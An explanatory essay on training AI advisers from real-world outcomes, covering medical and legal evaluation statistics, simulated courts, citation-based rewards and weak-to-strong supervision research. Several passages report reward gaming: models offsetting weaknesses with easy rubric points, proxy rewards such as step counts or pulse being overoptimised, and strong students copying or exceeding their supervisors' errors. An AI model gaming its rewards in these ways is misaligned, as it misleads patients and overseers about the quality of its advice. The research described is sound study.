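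An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer who credits the tool with helping her notice a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One such case among thousands of visits would hardly change the average, and a missed defect might not cause a treatment failure within two weeks. But a single case can't show how often the tool helps this way, or how often a false alarm sends a healthy child to a specialist.

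### Learning from old records

Hospitals already have records of millions of past outcomes, so a system might learn from these without waiting for new ones. The AI Clinician, a well-known attempt, suggests doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system's developers used the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from hospitals in Boston. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states by the patient's condition. For each state, the system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

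The states correspond to positions in Go and the doses to moves. The reward in such systems usually depends on whether the patient survives, which nobody knows until long after most of the doses. There are also no rules for which state a dose will lead to, so the developers have to estimate this by counting which states followed in past patients.

Suppose 60% of patients in one state who received dose A moved to a state with 90% survival, and the other 40% moved to a state with 50% survival. The value of dose A is then its expected survival rate, 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If dose B led to the better state only 40% of the time, its value would be 66%, and the system would recommend A. Repeating this calculation backwards from the final outcomes gives a value and a recommended dose for every state.

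The harder problem is to find out whether the recommendations are any good, because the doctors in the records weren't following them. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed from the results of an old one. A common method gives each past patient a weight,

w = product over all blocks of π(dose) / b(dose)

where π(dose) is the probability that the new policy would give the dose the patient received, and b(dose) is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated survival rate is the weighted average over all patients. Those whose treatment resembles the new policy count for more, and those who received something the policy would never give count for nothing.

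These weights can use up a large data set very quickly. Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and doctors gave that dose half the time. A patient who stayed for ten blocks, or 40 hours, has about a one in 1,000 chance of having received the recommended dose every time. If all 17,083 patients had stayed that long, only about 17 would count. With a survival rate of around 80%, an estimate from 17 patients could easily be wrong by 20 points in either direction. When weights are unequal, statisticians calculate the effective sample size as

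(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which gives 17 here and falls further if a few patients have very large weights. A policy close to what doctors already do keeps more of the data, but it also has less room to improve on them.

Larger data sets would help with that problem but not with confounding, which occurs when something outside the records influenced both the treatment and the result. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but the doctors can see that 100 of them are getting worse. A drug would raise survival from 40% to 50% among these patients, and from 80% to 90% among the others. The doctors give it to 80 of the patients who are getting worse and 20 of the others. On average, 58 of the 100 treated patients survive, compared with 72 of the 100 untreated ones. From the records, the drug appears to lower survival by 14 points, when it actually raises survival by 10.

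The same thing would happen with knee surgery. People with the worst pain are probably more likely to choose surgery, so a simple comparison of past patients could make the operation look worse than it is.

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that learned sepsis policies still face a "severe evaluation challenge". They propose a reward that combines factors linked to death with the indicators in treatment guidelines. This gives earlier feedback than survival alone, but it brings expert opinion back into the signal. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes a later sepsis system, trained on records from Amsterdam, whose policy was associated with lower mortality than the doctors' decisions. Its developers want to validate it on outside data before testing it at the bedside.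 But testing on more records can't rule out confounding if doctors elsewhere respond to the same unrecorded signs.

Chatbot logs have one advantage over hospital records, which is that the software picks each reply at random, using probabilities the developer can look up. Two people who send the same message may therefore get different advice by chance, so hidden differences in their knees can't systematically bias a comparison of how they do later. But the weights are a much bigger problem for text. If a new version of the model makes each of 300 tokens 5% more likely, the weight for that reply is 1.05^300, or more than two million. Developers would have to group replies into a few types, such as "exercise first" and "surgery first", and would lose the differences in wording and detail within each type.

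### How many people one comparison takes

A randomised trial avoids confounding, but it needs a lot of people to detect a small improvement. Suppose 50% of people are satisfied with their knee a year after the current advice, and a better version of the chatbot would raise that to 52%. The number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a trial of two equally good versions would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. For 50% and 52%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 people per group.

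| Success rate rises from 50% to | People per group |
|---|---|
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Rare outcomes also require many patients. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the size of the Penda estimate, takes about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Detecting a fall in deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4% to 0.3% takes about 55,000 per group. This fits the simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, which found that studying such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Trials that randomise clinicians, as theirs did, need even more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

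Improvement is far easier to measure in Go. Both versions of a program play in every game, so about 4,900 games are enough to detect that the new one wins 52% of the time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which is 4,900 in under five minutes. The knee comparison would take 19,600 people and a year of waiting, and it would show only whether one version of the chatbot was better than another.

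The comparison is a little unfair, because training doesn't need a statistically significant result for every change. A reward model can learn from individual noisy outcomes and apply a pattern from one conversation to many others, as the persuasion model did. But developers would still need a trial to confirm that the trained chatbot gave better advice.

Finding enough people may not be the main difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o. If one in 10,000 of them asked about a knee operation over a year, that would be 80,000 people. Even if only 39% answered a follow-up message, as in the first Penda study, about 31,000 would remain. That would be enough for the 52% comparison, but not enough to test separate advice for builders, runners and people over 80.

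### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero research, thinks AI systems should learn from outcomes anyway. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predict that a new generation of AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human writing and preferences.

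According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they propose basing rewards on measurable effects, such as resting heart rate or test results. Their examples include health assistants that follow a person's sleep and adjust their advice, and tutors that track a student for years. People could still give ratings, but only after experiencing the consequences, for example by rating how they felt after a workout. For the knee, a phone could count steps and ask about pain every week.

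Following up real outcomes would correct the poor timing of immediate user ratings. A health assistant might also notice a pattern that no doctor had seen, such as an exercise that helps only people who sleep badly. The persuasion studies support the general idea, because their systems improved using measured effects on real people. But those effects took minutes to appear, and some of Silver and Sutton's examples take years.

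When outcomes take a long time to observe, the results are out of date by the time they are available. Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had newer models by the time they published. They acknowledge that their result describes one moment in a fast-changing field. If each outcome took a year to observe, a chatbot could complete only ten rounds of learning in a decade.

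Developers could shorten the wait by training a model to predict the one-year result from the first few weeks, much as AlphaGo Zero's value estimate predicts the winner of a game. But they would still need one-year results from enough patients to check those predictions, and early signs can mislead. Someone who has had a knee operation will probably walk less in the first month than someone who started exercises. A chatbot rewarded for steps in that month would learn to advise against surgery, even for people who would walk much better a year after it.

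Quick physical measures can also improve without the person getting healthier. Some heart drugs, such as beta blockers, slow the resting pulse whether or not the patient needs them, so an assistant rewarded for a slow pulse might push people to ask for them. This would be the same problem as overoptimising against a reward model, except that the score would come from a sensor.

Consent limits how far such a system can experiment. AlphaGo Zero learned partly by trying bad moves, which harmed no one, but a chatbot that tries bad advice may hurt the person who follows it. Doctors generally accept randomising patients between treatments when nobody knows which is better, so a chatbot could fairly vary its advice in those cases. It could not try something that every surgeon considers dangerous, even though a few such ideas may turn out to be right. People seem willing to take part when researchers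 ask. In the Penda trial, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients refused. But those who agreed were letting a clinician use a second opinion, and they might feel differently about a chatbot that varied its advice to see what happened to them.

Missing replies can make two equally effective versions of the chatbot look different. Suppose each version advises 1,000 people about their knees, and 500 in each group get better. With the first version, 40% of people reply to the follow-up, whether they got better or not. The second version is more charming but overstates how much its advice will help. People who don't get better feel let down, and only 35% of them reply, compared with 40% of those who do get better. The developer then sees success rates of 50% for the first version and 53% for the second. This false gain is larger than the two-point improvement that would take 19,600 people to detect,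 and collecting more replies of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in it.

Someone also has to choose what to measure. Agweyu and colleagues call this an open question for tools that help with every kind of illness, because a measure for one disease misses most of the benefit and deaths are too rare to be useful. For advice about a single knee problem, a developer could ask each person at the start how much pain, walking distance, cost and time off work matter to them, then score the advice against those priorities. But people's priorities may change over a year, and a chatbot that helps them choose goals could learn to suggest easy ones.

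## Is legal advice closer to a game, because cases are won and lost?

Unlike the knee question, a lawsuit has two opposing sides, written rules about what each must prove, and a judge or jury who ends the contest with a verdict that binds both. A country's highest court can also make a contract void by ruling that it is, whereas a panel of surgeons can't make a knee healthy by declaring it so.

Verdicts cover only a small and unusual part of what people ask lawyers about, which limits what a model could learn from winning cases. A developer could train a legal adviser much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, by having copies of a model argue cases in a simulated court and rewarding the winner, but nobody has shown that a simulated court rules as a real one would. Law's advantage over medicine is mostly that software can look up legal citations.

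### Questions that never reach a judge

Suppose the person with the bad knee has the operation, develops an infection and asks a chatbot whether to sue the surgeon. The advice is tested in court only if the claim goes all the way to a ruling. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), estimate that around two-thirds of lawsuits in the United States settle. Judges also end many cases without a trial. In other countries the settlement rate is often 20% or lower, so courts there rule on a larger share of the disputes that reach them.

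Much legal work involves no dispute, so it produces no verdict. A good contract, for example, may be so clear that nobody disputes it. When Chen and colleagues studied the legal model Thomson, they asked lawyers to write tasks that reflected how they would use a language model in their daily work. Of the legal tasks, 43% were research questions, 35% were general legal questions and 6% were requests for help with drafting. Only 3% asked for advice on strategy, though some of the research was probably for live cases.

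Clients also want things that a verdict doesn't measure. The patient may care more about an apology than about money, or may prefer $40,000 next month to $50,000 after three years of litigation. The surgeon risks damage to their reputation as well as having to pay damages. Klerman and Lee give this as a reason malpractice defendants may have more at stake than the people suing them.

### Why the cases that go to trial are unusual

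Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, every dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Beyond a certain point the plaintiff (the person suing) wins, and short of it the defendant wins. Both sides know where that point is, but they can only estimate where their own dispute lies, with errors that follow a bell curve. Each side converts its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win, P for the plaintiff's figure and D for the defendant's. They go to trial if

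P − D > (C − S) / J

where J is the sum at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S is their combined cost of settling. In words, they go to trial when the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that the disagreement outweighs what both would save by settling.

Suppose the patient claims $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 and a settlement $5,000. The right-hand side is then 0.2, so the case goes to trial if P is more than 20 percentage points above D. In both disputes below, the patient's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to the patient than the surgeon's:

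| | Close case | Strong case for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's estimate of winning | 50% | 99.9% |
| Surgeon's estimate that the patient will win | 16% | 97.7% |
| Least the patient will accept | $40,000 | $89,900 |
| Most the surgeon will pay | $26,000 | $107,700 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

In the close case, the patient expects a trial to bring in $50,000 on average but would save $10,000 by settling, so the patient would accept any offer above $40,000. The surgeon expects to lose $16,000 and would also save $10,000, so the surgeon will offer at most $26,000. The same disagreement about the facts produces a gap of 34 points in the close case and about 2 points in the strong one, because most of a bell curve's area is near the middle. Close cases therefore tend to go to trial, and clear ones tend to settle.

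Priest and Klein are better known for a bolder prediction that, if both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials that plaintiffs win will approach 50% as the two sides' estimates become more accurate. They thought real litigation was close to that limit because only about 1% of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. According to Klerman and Lee, Priest and Klein overlooked the many cases that judges decide without a trial, and nearly all studies of trial win rates find a figure other than 50%. The basic claim about selection has held up much better, in later models and in most of the data.

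Some of the best data come from medical malpractice. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that did not. If half of 1,000 claims involved an error, 50 claims with an error and 115 without one would go to trial. Errors would then appear in 30% of the tried cases, when the true share was 50%, so a system trained only on trials might discourage a patient with a strong claim.

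A developer can't correct for settlement simply by assuming that strong claims settle. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, juries for a time gave verdicts even when the two sides had settled. They found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases but only 37% in the settled ones. A study of lawsuits in New York City found little or no selection. Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's view that nothing about the law can be inferred from trial results. In Priest and Klein's model, trials cluster around the legal standard, so they should be a better guide to where that standard lies than to how a typical claim will end.

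### A court made of language models

A simulated court could try every dispute, including those that would normally settle. In *AgentCourt*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) built one in which GPT-4o-mini played the judge, two lawyers, a clerk, the plaintiff and the defendant. In seven days they ran 1,000 trials based on civil cases from courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and they assigned the lawyers to sides at random.

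After each ruling, the lawyers reviewed the transcript and added to three sets of notes, on laws, debating experience and past cases, to consult in later trials. The notes covered the opponent's best arguments as well as their own. As in Google's Co-Scientist, the underlying network never changed. Both lawyers took notes whoever won, so the verdict did not serve as a reward. AgentCourt therefore has the form of self-play but lacks the step in which AlphaGo Zero learned from the result.

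The notes did seem to help. Professionals from a law firm compared the experienced lawyer agent with other versions in 40 cases. Against a version that could only look things up in the case database, it won 70% of the time, both for professional knowledge and for agility in responding to arguments. On 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, it answered 80 correctly, compared with 65 for the model without notes and 72 for the look-up version. Its eight-question lead over the look-up version could well be chance.

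Adding more trials soon made little difference. On professional knowledge, the agent with 1,000 trials beat one with 200 in 80% of human comparisons, but it beat one with 500 in only 52.5%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the debates and drafted the multiple-choice questions, which senior lawyers then corrected.

These tests measure how well the agents argue, not whether the simulated judge rules as a real court would. The researchers took their cases from published judgments, so they could have compared the simulated rulings with the real ones, but they don't report doing so. The judge had little guidance on how to rule beyond an instruction that the decision should "align with realistic circumstances".

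In one cargo dispute, for example, the experienced agent argued each side in turn against the ordinary version. It won $27,509.40 in compensation as the plaintiff's lawyer, and the judge found that the parties had an effective contract. When it represented the defendants, the judge found that the contract did not include them and dismissed every claim.

Chen, Fan and colleagues present the two victories as evidence of balanced ability. They would be in Go, where a stronger player should win with either colour. But whether a contract covers someone should not depend on who argues the case, and a client deciding whether to sue needs to know whether the contract covers them. Models rewarded by a judge that sides with the better advocate learn to argue, not to predict what a court will do. With only one run on each side, the ruling may have changed by chance, but random rulings would be no better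 as rewards.

A developer could test a simulated judge by giving it past cases with the rulings hidden and counting how often it reaches the same result. Even if it passed, the test would show that it was accurate only on disputes that went as far as a ruling.

### What software can check

Lawyers support their claims by citing statutes and earlier cases, and databases hold the full text of both. Chen and colleagues, who developed Thomson, based several of its training rewards on this.

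The simplest reward is the share of cited authorities that exist. Software extracts each citation and looks it up in a database. If the database is complete, this comes close to a win condition for one small part of the answer, because an invented case has no entry. A separate score discourages the model from citing one safe authority repeatedly. For example, an answer that cites a single case twice scores 0.71 instead of 1.

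Checking whether an authority supports the claim is harder. An AI judge splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the documents cited in the same paragraph. A claim scores 1.0 if it is supported, 0.5 if it is partly supported, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if its citation is irrelevant and 0 if its source contradicts it. Because an irrelevant citation scores lower than no citation, the model gains nothing by adding one. A claim without its own support still scores 1.0 if it follows from claims the judge has already verified.

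An invented answer to the patient who wants to sue might score as follows:

| Claim | Judge's finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You have two years to sue | Supported | 1.0 |
| The two years start when you discover the harm | Supported | 1.0 |
| The surgeon had to warn you about infection | Partly supported | 0.5 |
| Local juries tend to side with surgeons | No citation | 0.1 |
| Most such claims settle within a year | Irrelevant citation | 0.05 |
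| You can't sue the hospital | Contradicted | 0 |

The average is 0.44. Deleting the remark about juries would raise it to 0.51, even if the remark were true and the most useful part of the answer. An experienced lawyer's knowledge of local juries may not appear in any document, so this reward alone would teach a model to leave it out. Thomson's training also rewarded completeness, which would encourage the model to include the point if the experts who wrote the criteria had thought of it.

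While a smaller version of Thomson was being trained, the share of its claims that were supported rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The model quickly learned to attach citations, but it continued to misread them. The share of claims contradicted by their own sources peaked at 9% and ended about where it had started.

For legal reasoning, drafting and commercial work, an AI judge marks four to six criteria from 1 to 7. The reward is based on the geometric mean of the marks, which for five criteria is the fifth root of their product. An answer with marks of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 has the same ordinary average as one with five 5s, but its geometric mean is about 4.2 instead of 5. This makes it harder to offset a serious weakness with easy points, which models trained on medical rubrics learned to do. When the request is for a document, a response that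 isn't the right type of document scores 0 whatever its other merits.

The judges that mark these criteria can't look anything up. Chen and colleagues say the judges grade the quality of the reasoning and leave correctness to the citation checks. But an answer can describe a real case accurately and still rely on the wrong authority, because a later court overruled the case or because it applies in another state. If such an answer is well reasoned, it could pass all of these checks.

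The developers test for some of these failures separately. One test measures whether a model keeps relying on an overruled case when the user pushes it to, and another measures whether it notices that a question lacks an essential fact, such as the jurisdiction. Thomson scored 60.3% on these robustness tests, below both the model it was built from (66.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (78.2%). The citation rewards probably did not cause the drop, because an early stage of training, meant to change the model's values, had lowered the score to 42.2%, and the later stages recovered most of the loss.

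### What the attorney editors preferred

Chen and colleagues also ran a blind comparison. Thirty-five attorney editors, from recent graduates to senior staff, wrote 3,035 tasks, 2,009 of them legal. For each task, they saw one answer from Thomson and one from a rival system, in random order, and said which they preferred. On legal tasks, Thomson won 54% to 64% of the comparisons, depending on the rival, and lost 26% to 33%.

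The editors also rated each answer separately. A "yes" counted as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. The table shows Thomson's lead in points on the legal tasks:

| Rival | Legal soundness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | +7.9 | +7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.2 | +6.5 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +1.6 | +9.5 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.4 | +7.5 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.8 | +5.1 | +7.2 |

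The editors found Thomson's answers more complete and more useful, but barely more legally sound. Similarly, in an automatic test on 53 legal research questions, Thomson scored higher than the model it was built from on completeness (0.87 against 0.82) but slightly lower on whether its citations supported its claims (0.83 against 0.85).

The editors wrote questions in their own fields, so they could tell whether an answer addressed the problem, missed an issue they expected or was too long to use. They would find it harder to spot an overruled case they had never heard of, unless they looked it up. If 5% of Thomson's answers and 9% of a rival's contained a serious legal error, and the editors noticed half of them, the ratings would show a gap of two percentage points instead of four. The small differences in soundness therefore don't prove that the systems are equally accurate. The editors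 also couldn't know whether a client who followed the advice would have won, settled well or stayed out of court.

Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had general web search. When the developers removed Thomson's legal tools, the editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal tasks and the reduced one on 24%. That margin is about as large as Thomson's margins over its rivals, so the databases may explain much of its success. On the developers' own set of legal benchmarks, where every model had the same tools, Thomson averaged 78.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 78.3%.

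The comparison of complete systems may be more useful to a law firm choosing a product, since the databases come with the product. But it is weak evidence about training methods, because it can't separate what the model learned from what it could look up.

Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal database Westlaw, also ran the study itself, and the editors appear to have been its own staff. The blinding may not have been complete. A sample answer from an early version of Thomson includes a link to Westlaw, and editors who saw such links in the comparison could have guessed which system wrote the answer. The results on general questions are evidence against a strong bias towards the company's product, since the editors preferred Thomson only 43% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 40%.

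Thomson's results are more modest on tests created outside the company. On Stanford's LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, Thomson scored 82.3%, up from 78.8% for the model it was built from but behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.3%. On a benchmark of longer legal assignments from Harvey, a legal software company, it scored 85.7%, far above the original model's 70.6% and just below Claude Opus 4.8's 86.9%. Thomson's developers ran both tests. Vals AI, an outside evaluator, ran a third, Legal Research Bench, on which Thomson scored 73.4% with a single answer and 78.6% with fusion. The gains over the original model on the first two tests suggest that the training improved Thomson's legal work, but neither test shows the clear lead over rivals that the editors' preferences imply.

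## Can a system surpass the experts who judge it?

The attorney editors who compared Thomson with its rivals could reward only what they recognised as good legal work, and physicians who write medical rubrics have the same limitation. This leads to the objection that a model trained to satisfy such experts will at best write answers they would give full marks, even if better answers exist. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that its judges rate highly, so it improves where they are right but also learns their mistakes.

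Go programs could surpass human experts because the rules of the game, not expert judges, determined who won. In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and it won the game. If a panel of professionals had graded every move during training, the program might have learned to avoid that one. Advice has no final score that could show when a panel's judgment is wrong.

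The objection depends on three assumptions, each partly wrong: that experts are no better at judging answers than at writing them, that a group of experts judges no better than its individual members, and that a model learns its judges' mistakes as readily as their knowledge.

### Choosing a better answer than one's own

Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take half an hour. Some parts of advice are also easier to check than to write. A doctor who writes a reply at the end of a long shift may forget the warning about a locking knee, but would notice that another reply includes it.

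Best-of-N sampling can exploit this difference. Suppose a model's answers are on average as good as the doctor's own and vary as much. By the earlier estimate based on clinicians' ratings, the answer a doctor picks as the best of sixteen would be about 1.16 standard deviations better than the average answer. It would then be better than about seven-eighths of the answers the doctor would write. A model that learned from such choices to write at that level every time would surpass the doctor.

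Doctors judge a reply best when they can check what matters using the reply and the patient's records. They can see whether it names the risk of infection, or whether a drug suits someone with kidney disease, but not whether three months of exercise will help a particular patient's knee. A reply that recommends an early operation, explains it clearly and lists the risks might satisfy every surgeon who reads it, even if the patient would have recovered without surgery.

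A plausible answer can also mislead the person checking it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw a language model's answer and could keep or change their own, without being told whether the model was right. Seeing the model's answers raised their accuracy overall, but they sometimes trusted the model when it was wrong. Errors in advice are probably harder to spot, because advice has no short list of options. Debate can help, but mainly when a debater can point to evidence the judge can check.

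### What a panel adds, and what it can't remove

Averaging several experts' ratings gives a more reliable score than asking one. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the improvement. If the ratings of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of that size. If ρ is 0.3, a panel of five raters has a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. The panel's average ratings are better than a typical member's, so a model trained on them could surpass that member.

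However, the formula measures how well panels agree, not whether they are right. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.7 comes from errors that differ from one expert to the next. The other 0.3 is common to all the experts. It may consist entirely of true quality, or it may include a shared error, such as a tendency to overrate replies that recommend surgery. If the shared error accounts for 0.1 and is unrelated to true quality, the panel's correlation with true quality is

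√(0.2 / (0.3 + 0.7/k))

| Raters | Reliability | Correlation with true quality, no shared error | Correlation with true quality, shared error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

With the shared error, no panel can exceed 0.82, however large it is. A developer can't tell from the ratings which of the last two columns applies, because the reliability is the same in both.

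Doctors have made shared errors of this kind. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Before the trial, a larger panel of cardiologists would only have endorsed the drugs more consistently.

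A Houston trial surprised knee surgeons in 2002. Researchers assigned 180 people with knee arthritis to keyhole surgery or a sham operation, and over two years the surgery worked no better than the sham.

A panel of AI judges may share even more of its errors. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time, while three language models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time. The models agreed with the physicians only 57.9% of the time, so their agreement with one another may reflect similar training more than better judgement. Not all of the physicians' disagreements were errors, since ethical questions often have more than one defensible answer.

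### Imitation that removes mistakes

A model trained on many people's work can average out their mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on online chess games, only from players up to a set rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500, as long as they almost always picked the most likely move.

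Their argument depends on that condition. A model that imitates a group perfectly and picks moves at random with the group's probabilities performs at the group's average, which can't be higher than its best member's performance. If it always picks the most likely move instead, it works like a majority vote.

The same effect can combine different kinds of expertise. Suppose one doctor always answers questions about knees correctly and guesses on questions about hearts, while another does the reverse. On a test with four options per question, split evenly between the two subjects, each doctor scores 62.5% on average. A model that imitates an equal mixture of the two gives the right option a probability of 62.5% and each wrong option 12.5%. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it also scores 62.5% on average, but if it always picks the most likely option, it scores 100%.

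In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this selection of skills from removing noise, and add a third way for a model to surpass its sources, which they call skill generalisation. They find that all three depend on the diversity of the training data.

The chess results show why diversity matters. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random slips, but that the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000 is not just random slips. The stronger players' moves also varied less, so the model had less disagreement to average out. The researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A model trained on tired doctors might learn to advise like rested ones, but it would still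 recommend the heart drugs if all the doctors did.

### Strong students with weak teachers

A model may also know things that its supervisor doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model as the supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. They measured the

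performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, then the supervisor's labels have recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only copied its supervisor would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

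The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, a GPT-4 model supervised by a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that reinforces the student's confident answers, even when they contradict the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues think that the weak labels mostly specify the task, and that the student already learned much of what it needs in earlier training.

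The students recovered only about 10% of the gap on the task closest to judging advice, which was predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. They also copied many of their supervisors' errors. In some runs, the student's accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. With unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way should imitate its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes.

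Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Their large models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text exists for advice better than any expert's. Future models may also be very good at predicting what human judges will say, which would make it easier for them to copy the judges' mistakes.

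Later theory ties the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relationship as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that vanishes only in an ideal case. A student that agrees with its teacher about everything has no misfit, so it gains nothing. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar result and advises developers to avoid training for too long on a weak teacher's labels.

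Disagreeing with a teacher helps a student only if the student drops the teacher's mistakes and keeps its knowledge. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Suppose one doctor marks 20% of knee replies wrongly, at random, and another marks only 10% wrongly, but always ones that leave out the locking warning. A model can easily learn the second doctor's error because it follows a rule. The first doctor's errors follow no pattern and tend to cancel out, so that doctor could be the better teacher.

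*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student often ends up worse than its supervisors when new examples differ from the training examples. Their method reduces this problem by learning how much weight to give each of several supervisors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that strong models can become confidently wrong in their supervisors' blind spots. Both dangers apply to advice, since people bring unusual problems and a better adviser would be most useful in a doctor's blind spots.

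The most impressive recent result came from a search with a definite score to aim for. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 invent and test ways of training a strong model on weak labels. Two of the researchers first spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The Claude agents reached 97% after another five days, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding.

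During the search, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. This score was based on correct labels that they couldn't see. Nobody has such labels for advice better than any expert's. On chat preferences, the labels record people's opinions, so a perfect score would only match those opinions. One of the agents' leading methods produced no clear gain when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect they adapted the method poorly.

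### When physicians edit a model's answers

HealthBench offers a more direct test, because OpenAI had physicians answer some of its questions, either unaided or by editing answers from models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of the September 2024 models, while physicians working unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians.

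Physicians could evidently still add to or correct the answers of 2024 models. Half a year later, newer models' answers met physicians' criteria better than physicians' own answers did. This supports the view that experts can describe a better answer than they usually write. But the result doesn't show that the models went beyond what physicians know, because physicians wrote the criteria.

The comparison also favoured the models. Doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledges. Most of the points in HealthBench's rubrics are for including particular information, so a physician who cuts a long answer to the two sentences the patient needs could lose points. GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models tested, although its marks agreed with physicians' marks about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

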